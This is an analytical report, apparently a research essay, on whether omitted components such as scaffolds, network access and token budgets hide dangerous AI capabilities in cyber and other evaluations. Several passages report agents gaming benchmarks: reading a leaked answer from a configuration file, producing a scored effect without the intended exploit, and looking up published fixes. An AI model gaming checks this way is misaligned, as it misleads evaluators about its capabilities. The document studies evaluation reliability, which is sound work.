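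Closing the network doesn't remove every shortcut. CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to one Cybench challenge accidentally left in a configuration file. On a non-public version of CVE-Bench, the web-application benchmark, several models produced the required effect on the target server without exploiting the intended flaw. The automatic scorer checked only for the effect, so it counted these attempts as successes. Successful shortcuts were fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but unsuccessful attempts to take them were much more common.

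Blocking network access to prevent inflated scores can also break a tool the model needs. OpenCode, one of the scaffolds that Liu and Han compared, downloads part of its search tool the first time it runs, and that download fails without the network. Liu and Han noticed this and installed the missing part in advance. Otherwise, their block on network access could have lowered OpenCode's scores for a reason unrelated to the model.

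### The setup error in Zero Energy

AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. But the models started with more access than AISI intended. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a configuration mistake let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. They still had no login credentials, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if they already had a foothold in the network.

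The mistake matters most for judging whether the models could have broken in from outside, because they didn't have to. It matters much less for the evidence about what they did next. AISI saw the models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same network show that not every recent model could compromise it.

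AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity. A strict reader could object that one of the two conditions for that rating requires an attack to run from start to finish, and this one began from an existing foothold. But the rating didn't rest on Zero Energy alone, since OpenAI's own expert-led tests had already supported it for GPT-6 Astra. The setup error was probably inert for the rating, though it did affect the narrower question of whether the model could get in from outside.

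Other features of the environment helped the models. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines, that the software lacked the most recent security updates, and that no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. But the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. The network was smaller than most real ones, and Thesis9 points out that this gave the models fewer possible ways in but also less to search through.

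AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for the configuration it tested, since the models did succeed there and might do more with better elicitation, but the same models might do worse on a correctly configured version of the network. In its next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting outside the network separately from starting with a foothold, which should show how much the extra access helped.

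## Token budgets

A model that can search, run programs and correct its mistakes still has to stop when it reaches the token cap. Evaluators set caps to keep tests affordable and comparable. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular wrote in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that caps on tokens, turns, time or spending "implicitly assume extra budget won't significantly change estimated performance". They added that this assumption appeared to be breaking down in cybersecurity for models released since November 2025.

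AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tasks with very large caps, of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

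The token budget may be the easiest component for an attacker to change. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Evaluators bear most of the expense because they have to repeat many tasks several times.

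### How a model uses extra tokens

AISI's token caps count both what the model reads and what it writes. The model rereads the record at every turn, so 500 turns with a 100,000-token record use 50 million tokens, even if the model writes very little.

A larger token budget lets the model take more steps, which matters when an attack has many stages, and gives it time to recover from mistakes. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of using the same number of tokens, with Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several separate answers passed 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its work in response to feedback passed 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop passed 93% and the best of several answers passed 78%. Each task accounts for almost 7 points, but this reversal is too large for one or two tasks to explain. Reasoning without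 feedback levelled off well below 100%.

Long attempts also need a scaffold that compacts the record of earlier steps. Without one, the context window would fill up before the model reached a higher token cap, and an evaluator who raised the cap could easily conclude that the budget was inert.

Finally, a model with tokens left can submit another answer if the test allows it. This helps most when the model gets feedback on whether its last answer was wrong. A hacker usually gets this feedback at once, because the attack either works or fails.

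### Results on seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect extended beyond hacking by running six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five other benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, all used the same simple scaffold with compaction and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

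| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
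| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct, even one the model later replaced. When the model had no feedback, counting only its first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

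Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. Some published TerminalBench results, however, are based on the equivalent of only about 1 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. On TerminalBench, then, a cap of 7 million tokens gave nearly the same result as a cap of 10 million, but a cap of 1 million did not.

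McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI runs on two hacking benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models. They treated a score as having levelled off if, at the cap, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the two that had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

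On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the knowledge, or that the automatic grader or the scaffold may have limited the scores.

Even on HealthBench, how the models used their tokens mattered. Dividing the budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of questions on which at least one answer passed a set score from 50% to 78%. But someone without the grader's scores would still have to work out which of the ten answers was good.

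### A threshold between two budgets

AISI illustrates how this could affect a safety decision with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the capability threshold is 20%, the model is below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings, so each one adds 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points. With a budget of *B* million tokens, the success rate in per cent is then

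*C*(*B*) = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(*B* / 2).

The model needs another 15 points to reach the 20% threshold, which takes about 2.8 doublings of the token budget, so it crosses the threshold at about 2 × 2^2.8 ≈ 14 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the test at 10 million tokens would measure about 17.5% and conclude the model was below the threshold, although an attacker could get it to exceed the threshold by spending a few dollars more.

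The figure of 14 million assumes that the gains were even, which two measurements can't confirm. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget peaked and then declined. If the gains in AISI's example also shrank as the budget grew, the model would cross the threshold before 14 million tokens. If most tasks needed very long attempts, it would cross later.

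Could the evaluator get the same information from many short attempts? Twenty-five attempts of 2 million tokens use as much as one attempt of 50 million. If the model had an independent 5% chance on every task at every attempt, it would solve

1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72%

of the tasks at least once, far more than the 30% from one long attempt. But if it always solved the same one task in 20 and never the others, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so it can't tell the evaluator which is true.

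In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, dividing the largest budget among ten attempts added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 3 to 6 points on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where the model works step by step with tools. Hacking is more like the last three, so short hacking attempts are probably a poor substitute for long ones. McFadyen and colleagues didn't make this comparison on the hacking benchmarks.

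### Effects on forecasts

Forecasters often track progress by how quickly models' time horizons double. A low token cap distorts this measure because longer tasks need more tokens and so are cut off first. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and AISI estimates that a week's work would need billions. No model completed The Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

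For its hacking tasks, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. With the lower cap, AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes

log₂(7) × 4.7 ≈ 13 months,

so a forecaster who relied on the lower cap would have been about a year behind on what existing models could do.

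The forecaster would also have underestimated the pace of progress. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million. If horizons at the lower cap were still doubling every 4.7 months, they would be doubling every 2.9 months at the higher cap. A developer that planned its safeguards around the slower trend would fall further behind with each new model.

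These estimates are rough, and they apply to narrow hacking tasks. METR (2026) warns that time horizons are imprecise and can differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Even within hacking, AISI found much less progress on a simulated industrial control system, where the most recent models in its study completed fewer than two of seven steps on average.

### Where larger budgets made little difference

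In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested whether more computation would raise the model's biology scores. They had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question independently, then took the most popular answer. Adding more copies didn't improve the results. Voting can only help if the correct answer is already the most common one. If a model picks the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The result is good evidence against voting as a way to elicit biological knowledge, but the test didn't measure what the model could have done with a longer search for the answer.

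In cybersecurity, letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next actions also added little. Retrying whole challenges helped, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

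METR's scaffold comparison is harder to reconcile with AISI's results. In that comparison, raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. The measurement was preliminary, and such estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put the model's horizon in its standard set-up at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. But imprecision probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. In AISI's frontier estimates, a twentyfold budget made the horizon seven times as long, which implies that a fourfold budget would make it about two and a half times as long, and METR is unlikely to have described an increase that large as barely any change.

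One possible explanation is that METR's tasks left less room for improvement. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and a budget of 8 million tokens may have been enough for most of the others. AISI accepts that, given METR's results, its own findings may not hold for all software tasks.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found diminishing returns from extra tokens among models from every period, mostly on question-answering benchmarks. This conflicts with AISI's results less than it seems to, because if each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, each additional token already adds less than the one before. Ruiloba Portilla also reports plateaus, which do conflict with AISI's results. However, the analysis compares different models that used different numbers of tokens, and doesn't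 follow each model as its budget grows. Most of the benchmarks also gave models little opportunity to test their answers and try again.

### Why the assumption stopped holding

According to AISI and Irregular, extra budget rarely changed results until recently because many models soon stopped making progress. These models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so more tokens only prolonged a failed attempt.

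A simple model shows how much better recovery can change this. Suppose that for every million tokens an agent uses, it solves the task at a rate *s* and makes a mistake it can't recover from at a rate *f*. Its chance of success within *B* million tokens is

*s* / (*s* + *f*) × (1 − e^(−(*s* + *f*)*B*)).

Take two agents that both have *s* = 0.02. The older one gets stuck easily, with *f* = 0.4, and the newer one rarely does, with *f* = 0.02. (These numbers are invented.)

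| Budget | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 50 million tokens | 4.8% | 43% |

At 2 million tokens, an evaluator with a few dozen tasks couldn't tell the older agent from the newer one. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens adds about 2 points to the older agent's score and 39 to the newer one's. An evaluator who had tested the effect of the budget on the older agent could correctly have called the budget inert for most thresholds, but would have been wrong to assume this also held for its successor.

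Real models have changed in roughly this way, though less neatly. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently, but didn't always use fewer tokens. Ruiloba Portilla likewise found that newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores peaked. But older models also gained substantially from larger budgets in the tests by AISI and Irregular, so the assumption was probably never as safe as evaluators thought. AISI also can't say exactly how much of the change came from the models rather than the scaffolds.

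Evaluators can easily miss when the assumption fails. If they keep last year's cap to make the comparison fair, the new model will usually still beat the old one, so nothing will look wrong. Readers often can't check either. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 didn't state a token budget.

Falling prices also make larger budgets affordable. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of achieving a given score on a standard set of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year, although other ways of calculating it gave very different figures. If the 73-fold estimate is right, a result that costs $1,000 this year would cost about $14 next year.

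Some limits on the budget may matter less as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less than older ones from dividing their tokens among separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test that allows only one attempt may therefore miss less of what models like these can do than it did with older models, provided the attempt is long enough.

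## How often a component has added capability unexpectedly

Better scaffolds, web access and larger token budgets have sometimes raised a model's scores a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. Evaluators who have to leave out a component like these have no reliable figure for how often the omission matters. To produce one, researchers would need to list every component they tested, including those that had no effect, define what counts as a large effect, and predict each component's effect before testing it.

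The prediction matters because a component can add capability without surprising the evaluators. Suppose they add 20 tools to a model one at a time, and eight of the tools raise its success rate by more than 10 percentage points. If the evaluators predicted seven of those gains, tools often add capability, but only one test in 20 produced a surprise. If they predicted none of the gains, the tools' effects are the same, but the evaluators are poor judges of what they can safely leave out.

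If evaluators forecast well and give ranges meant to contain 90% of the results, about 5% of them should still land above the range, assuming that misses are equally likely on either side. A much higher share would show that the evaluators underestimate what components add.

### A common scale for gains

It is hard to choose one cut-off for every benchmark, because ten more points on a mathematics test may be a much bigger improvement than ten more on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first broad attempt at a common scale. They surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, and asked how much more training computation would have given the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation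 *C* reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without the technique would need computation *C*′ to reach that score, the gain is

*C*′ / *C*.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Its training took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and the fine-tuning added about 0.1% to that. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, whose training took about 20 times as many operations (3.1 × 10^23). Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. It did not improve significantly on translation, although it had a translation tool.

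Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least some benchmarks, and some had a gain above 20. Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in the individual estimates, which they calculated from other researchers' published results. Toolformer and GPT-3, for example, belong to different model families, so the tools may not explain the whole difference in their performance. METR (2024) avoided this problem in its study of GPT-4 by leaving out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model.

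The scale can also make a small improvement look enormous. A technique that adds 4 points on a benchmark has a gain of 10^(4/20), or about 1.6, if ten times as much training computation adds 20 points. If ten times as much adds only 2 points, its gain is 10^(4/2), or 100. One of the survey's extrapolations produced a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

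A more serious problem for anyone who wants a rate is that researchers mostly publish techniques that worked, and may test them on the benchmarks that show them at their best. The survey's results for AlphaCode, a system that solves programming problems, give some idea of what this hides. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion weights:

| Technique added | Problems solved |
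|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Masked language modelling | 6.6% |
| Tempering | 7.7% |
| Tags and ratings | 6.8% |
| Value conditioning | 10.6% |
| GOLD, a method of learning from demonstrations | 12.4% |
| Clustering of candidate solutions | 12.2% |

Three of the additions raised the score and three lowered it, though the smaller changes may be noise. The survey treats all six as a single technique with a gain of about 6, so a count based on it would record one success instead of three successes and three failures. The developers also reported only the techniques they thought worth reporting, so the failure rate among everything they tried may have been higher.

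The survey doesn't record what anyone expected, so it can't show which gains were surprises. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel later tried to forecast gains on the same scale. They warn that their write-up contains a lot of guesswork, but even a rough forecast can be compared with later results to see which gains were unexpected.

### Predictions fixed in advance

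In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered a comparison of three scaffolds, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Five models attempted 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, at two levels of difficulty. Each model tried every question three times in each scaffold. The first scaffold was ReAct, the simple loop. The second, which Starace calls multi-agent, divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools and then followed it.

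Starace made four predictions:

- *At least one model's best and worst scaffolds would differ by 10 points or more on the easier questions.* This held. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.9% in two of the scaffolds and 22.6% in the one that planned first.
- *The most capable models would depend less on the scaffold.* This held among the Claude models on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap in the study, at 28 points. Both findings exclude runs that a software fault had ended.
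- *The multi-agent scaffold would beat ReAct on the harder questions but not on the easier ones.* This mostly held for the Claude models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or GPT-5.5.
- *Planning first would help with questions that involve reading files.* This failed. Only one of ten combinations of model and difficulty supported it, and that result disappeared when Starace excluded the faulty runs.

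Haiku did no better in either of the more elaborate scaffolds than in ReAct, and one of them halved its score. The successful prediction about a 10-point gap is therefore not evidence of added capability.

Starace reports every combination, so a rate can be calculated for this one study. Comparing the two elaborate scaffolds with ReAct, for five models at two levels, gives 20 comparisons. The score rose by at least 10 points in three, fell by at least 10 in two, and changed by less in the other 15. Starace had predicted two of the large gains, both from the multi-agent scaffold on the harder questions. None of the four predictions covered the third, a 17-point gain for Gemini when it planned first. The scaffolds therefore added a lot of capability in 15% of the comparisons, and in 5% they did so without a matching prediction.

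These percentages depend heavily on how failed runs are counted. The software could not handle an error code from Anthropic's service, which spoiled 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two elaborate scaffolds. The figures above count failed runs as wrong answers. Counting only completed runs gives eight large gains, one large loss and 11 smaller changes, which raises the share of large gains from 15% to 40%. The higher figure may be too high, since the failed runs may have involved harder questions. ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the scaffold's structure.

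*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) also set the smallest meaningful effect in advance, at 2 percentage points in either direction, but it measured safety, such as resistance to bias and flattery, rather than capability. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. With 60,112 responses, Gringras could distinguish these effects from zero, but both were within the 2-point margin and so too small to matter. A third scaffold, which divides each question into parts, lowered the score by 7.3 points, probably because the parts usually left out the answer options. Its effect varied widely by model. On the same flattery questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Only one of four predictions about particular benchmarks came true.

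### Higher scores without more capability

A component can raise a score without making the model better at the task. Web access did this when DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair. In a less obvious case, Xu and Chen (2026, *What Does a Harness Repair?*) used an automatic search to find better harnesses for Qwen3-14B on a set of questions about ageing. With its reasoning mode off, the model scored 20.3%. Two harnesses from the search raised this to about 54%.

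The new harnesses had mostly led the model to give the common answer, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a large gain in capability. Always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9%, and on the questions about mortality, the model in the new harnesses answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time. Comparing the result with a constant answer exposed the problem. Repeating the test would not have, because the improvement also appeared on a separate set of questions, at 30 and 32 points.

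Xu and Chen also cite a study of 21 cases in which a search had significantly improved a harness's score on the questions used for the search. The study attributed an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting, meaning the harness had adapted to those particular questions. A list of unexpected gains compiled without checking for such effects would overstate how often components add capability.

### Fifteen results

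The table below collects results on fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and token budgets. The strict definition of an inert component requires a published capability threshold, which few of the tests had, so the table uses Starace's cut-off instead. A component counts as active if it raised the result by at least 10 percentage points, harmful if it lowered the result by at least 10, and inert otherwise. For time horizons, the cut-off is a doubling or a halving. "Implied" means that evaluators acted as if they held an expectation but didn't state it as a prediction.

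| Component and test | What evaluators expected | What they found | Written down beforehand? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hacking challenges, gpt-oss | Open question | Gain within the margin of error | None known | Inert |
| Tools, prompting and answer selection, GPT-4 (METR) | Open question | 8 points higher | None known | Inert |
| Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | One scaffold would compare models fairly | 36 points higher | Implied | Active |
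| Claude Code instead of ReAct, Claude Opus 4.5 | Open question | No clear difference in time horizon | None known | Inert |
| Attack harness, Claude Sonnet 5 | A ranking without the harness would be informative | Rivalled a model that had scored 67 points more | Implied | Active |
| Planning and checking, GPT-5 on website hacking | Open question | 9 points higher per attempt | None known | Inert |
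| XBOW's platform, GPT-5 | Scaffolding could substantially improve results | Large improvement over earlier models, cause uncertain | Yes, as a warning | Unclear |
| Planning first, Claude Haiku 4.5 on easier GAIA questions | A 10-point gap between scaffolds for some model | 23 points lower | Yes | Harmful |
| Multi-agent scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 on harder GAIA questions | Better than ReAct | 14 points higher | Yes | Active |
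| Browser and new model, ChatGPT agent on literature searches | Small improvements could add up | 4 of 10 right, against 1.5 for o3 | Published with the results | Unclear |
| Browser, gpt-oss on hacking challenges | Open question | Useful 4% of the time | None known | Inert |
| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, AISI's hacking tasks | Little change | Time horizon of 14 hours instead of 2 | Implied | Active |
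| 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks | Open question | Time horizon barely changed | None known | Inert |
| Larger token budgets, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam | Open question | About 12 points higher | None known | Active |
| Larger token budgets, two software benchmarks and HealthBench | Open question | Less than 2 points higher | None known | Inert |

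Five components were active, seven inert and one harmful, and two results are unclear. The one-third share of active components isn't a reliable estimate of how often a component adds a lot of capability, because researchers chose what to test and publish, and some of these results attracted attention because they were large. The counts also depend on the cut-off and on how results are divided into rows. With a cut-off of 8 points, seven components would be active and five inert. Starace's study could supply 20 rows instead of two, and the last two rows, which come from a single study, could become five. The results also aren't independent, since Claude Opus 4.5 appears in three rows.

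The table supports even weaker conclusions about surprises. Only one of the five active components, the multi-agent scaffold, had a prediction on record, and that prediction was a gain. The best candidates for surprises are the CORE-Bench result, the attack harness and AISI's token budgets, but in those cases the evaluators' expectations are only implied. An evaluator may, for example, cap the token budget to save money while knowing that a larger one would help.

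OpenAI gave an explicit warning about GPT-5 but did not estimate how much capability might be added, so almost no result could have contradicted the warning. A developer that attaches the same warning to every model allows for surprises in general but does not predict any particular one.

### What papers disclose

Researchers often can't reconstruct the missing information later. Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* audit used a language model to extract details from academic papers that evaluate AI in applied fields. It identified 18,574 such papers, about a quarter of which had readable full text. Of the 3,052 full texts where they could determine which settings applied, only 36 (1.2%) disclosed all of those settings. About 72% of papers described how they had prompted the model, but only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had any.

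If a paper doesn't mention tools and a later test with a search engine succeeds, readers can't tell whether the search engine made the difference. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the test date, and without it readers can't tell whether a prediction came before the result.

The audit's main finding clearly depends on test dates, which most papers left out. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the typical paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available, on an index where GPT-5 scores 150. For papers without a date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score on the index, the typical gap was 3.52 points, though those papers may also differ from the rest in other ways.

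The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

### Records that would give a rate

To estimate how often components add capability unexpectedly, an evaluator could first list the components that a test leaves out or holds fixed. For each one, the evaluator would record the configuration it would join, the expected range of change, and the size of change that would alter the decision. The evaluator would then test a random sample, because testing only the most promising components would exaggerate the rate. The rate would be the share of tested components whose effect was both above the predicted range and large enough to alter the decision. The evaluator would publish every result, including failures, along with the date, the full configuration and the treatment of failed runs.

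Much of this is already standard in preregistered research. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template and argues that these experiments need preregistration more than most, because researchers can cheaply rerun them with another model, prompt or setting until they like the result, and readers can rarely tell. Preregistration alone would not show how often components add capability unexpectedly, because researchers would still choose which components to study. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for reporting the configuration, and estimate that most papers could cover its three core items in about 500 characters.

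The number of tests needed is manageable for a group of developers, though not for a single evaluation. If *n* randomly chosen components produce no unexpected gains, the highest rate *r* that is still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05.

With 15 components, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take about 60 components. Developers would also have to keep adding new tests, because a token budget that made little difference to one generation of models has made a large difference to the next.

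## Whether the lesson from physics carries over to AI evaluations

Without a reliable rate of surprises, evaluators can't calculate how far to distrust a test that finds no dangerous capability. The physical cases suggest an indirect argument for distrusting it more than its statistics alone would warrant:

1. A negative result supports a release decision only if the evaluator is right about which components matter.
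2. Expert teams in physics have been wrong about which components matter, and their predictions missed by large margins.
3. AI systems have at least as many poorly understood components, and people keep changing them after the test.
4. So a negative result deserves less confidence than its error bars imply.

Error bars cover only random variation between attempts in one configuration. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at an attack, its true success rate in that configuration is probably below 3%. The calculation would give the same bound if the evaluator had forgotten to install the debugger, even though the model might succeed more often with it.

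### The probability that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this kind of argument into probabilities. Their subject was global catastrophes, such as a hypothetical accident at a particle collider, which experts often judge to be extremely unlikely. They point out that an expert's figure is the probability of the catastrophe *if the expert's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

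P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For an AI evaluation, let *X* mean that some reachable configuration has the dangerous capability, and *A* that the evaluator was right about what matters. Suppose the chance of the capability is 1% if the evaluation is sound. Suppose also that the evaluation has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that the chance of the capability is then 30%. (All these numbers are invented.) The total is

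0.01 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.039,

or 3.9%, and about three quarters of it comes from the possibility that the evaluation is unsound. If missing the capability would cost 49 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability exceeds 2%. It would therefore do without them if it believed the evaluation's 1%, but not if it allowed for the evaluation being wrong.

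The correction here is a factor of four rather than a thousand. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their method matters most when the expert's estimate is tiny. An evaluator whose initial estimate was 10% would raise it to only 12%.

The result depends heavily on the two numbers that nobody can measure well:

| Chance the evaluation is unsound | Total if the capability is 3% likely in that case | Total if it is 30% likely | Total if it is 60% likely |
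|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 18.7% |

If there is a 10% chance that the evaluation is unsound, a developer who wants the total probability of the capability to be below 2% has to believe that the capability would be less than 11% likely even in that case. The developer can at least argue about that figure, because it is roughly the probability one would assign without the evaluation. It may be far below 11% for a small model well behind others that lack the capability, and above 11% for a new model whose predecessor nearly reached the threshold. But distrust of the test can't justify a high figure by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists.

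### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that specifies which bodies to include, and a correct calculation. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate:

P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

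In an AI evaluation, the theory is an account of what test performance shows about capability, the model is the choice of tasks and configuration, and the calculation is the scoring. If the theory, model and calculation had 98%, 94% and 98% chances of being right, the evaluation would be sound about 90% of the time. Wrongly assuming inertness is an error in the model, while the CORE-Bench grader's rejection of correct answers was an error in the calculation.

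*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a more specific list of what an evaluator assumes when arguing that a model is safe because it failed a test: that the evaluators considered every route to harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that the elicitation was adequate. The assumption of inertness mostly concerns elicitation, but an omitted component can also undermine the other two assumptions. For example, a new tool might let a model skip the step that the test task measures.

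A mistake about the components matters less when the model is far below the threshold, so the argument casts the most doubt on negative results that were close to the threshold.

### Cases chosen in hindsight

People remember Castle Bravo and the Hanford reactor for their failed predictions, but the same community of physicists also made predictions that held. When Fermi's team tested its first reactor in December 1942, Fermi predicted that pulling a control rod out another 12 inches would start a reaction that kept growing. It did, doubling every two minutes until he shut it down. Other physicists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

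The best reply is that the argument doesn't depend on these cases for a rate. A few examples are enough to show that careful experts with a lot at stake can leave out something decisive, and the rate can come from elsewhere. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also estimate that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of drug administrations. These figures make it unreasonable to treat the chance of error as zero, but they don't measure how often experts wrongly treat a component as inert, so they can't support the 10% in the example above.

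The full Castle series is a slightly fairer sample than Bravo alone, since nobody would have picked the other five tests for their results. Five of the six yields, including Bravo's, differed from the predicted values by more than 40%, and only Nectar's was close. But these were new designs, and we are looking at this series only because of Bravo.

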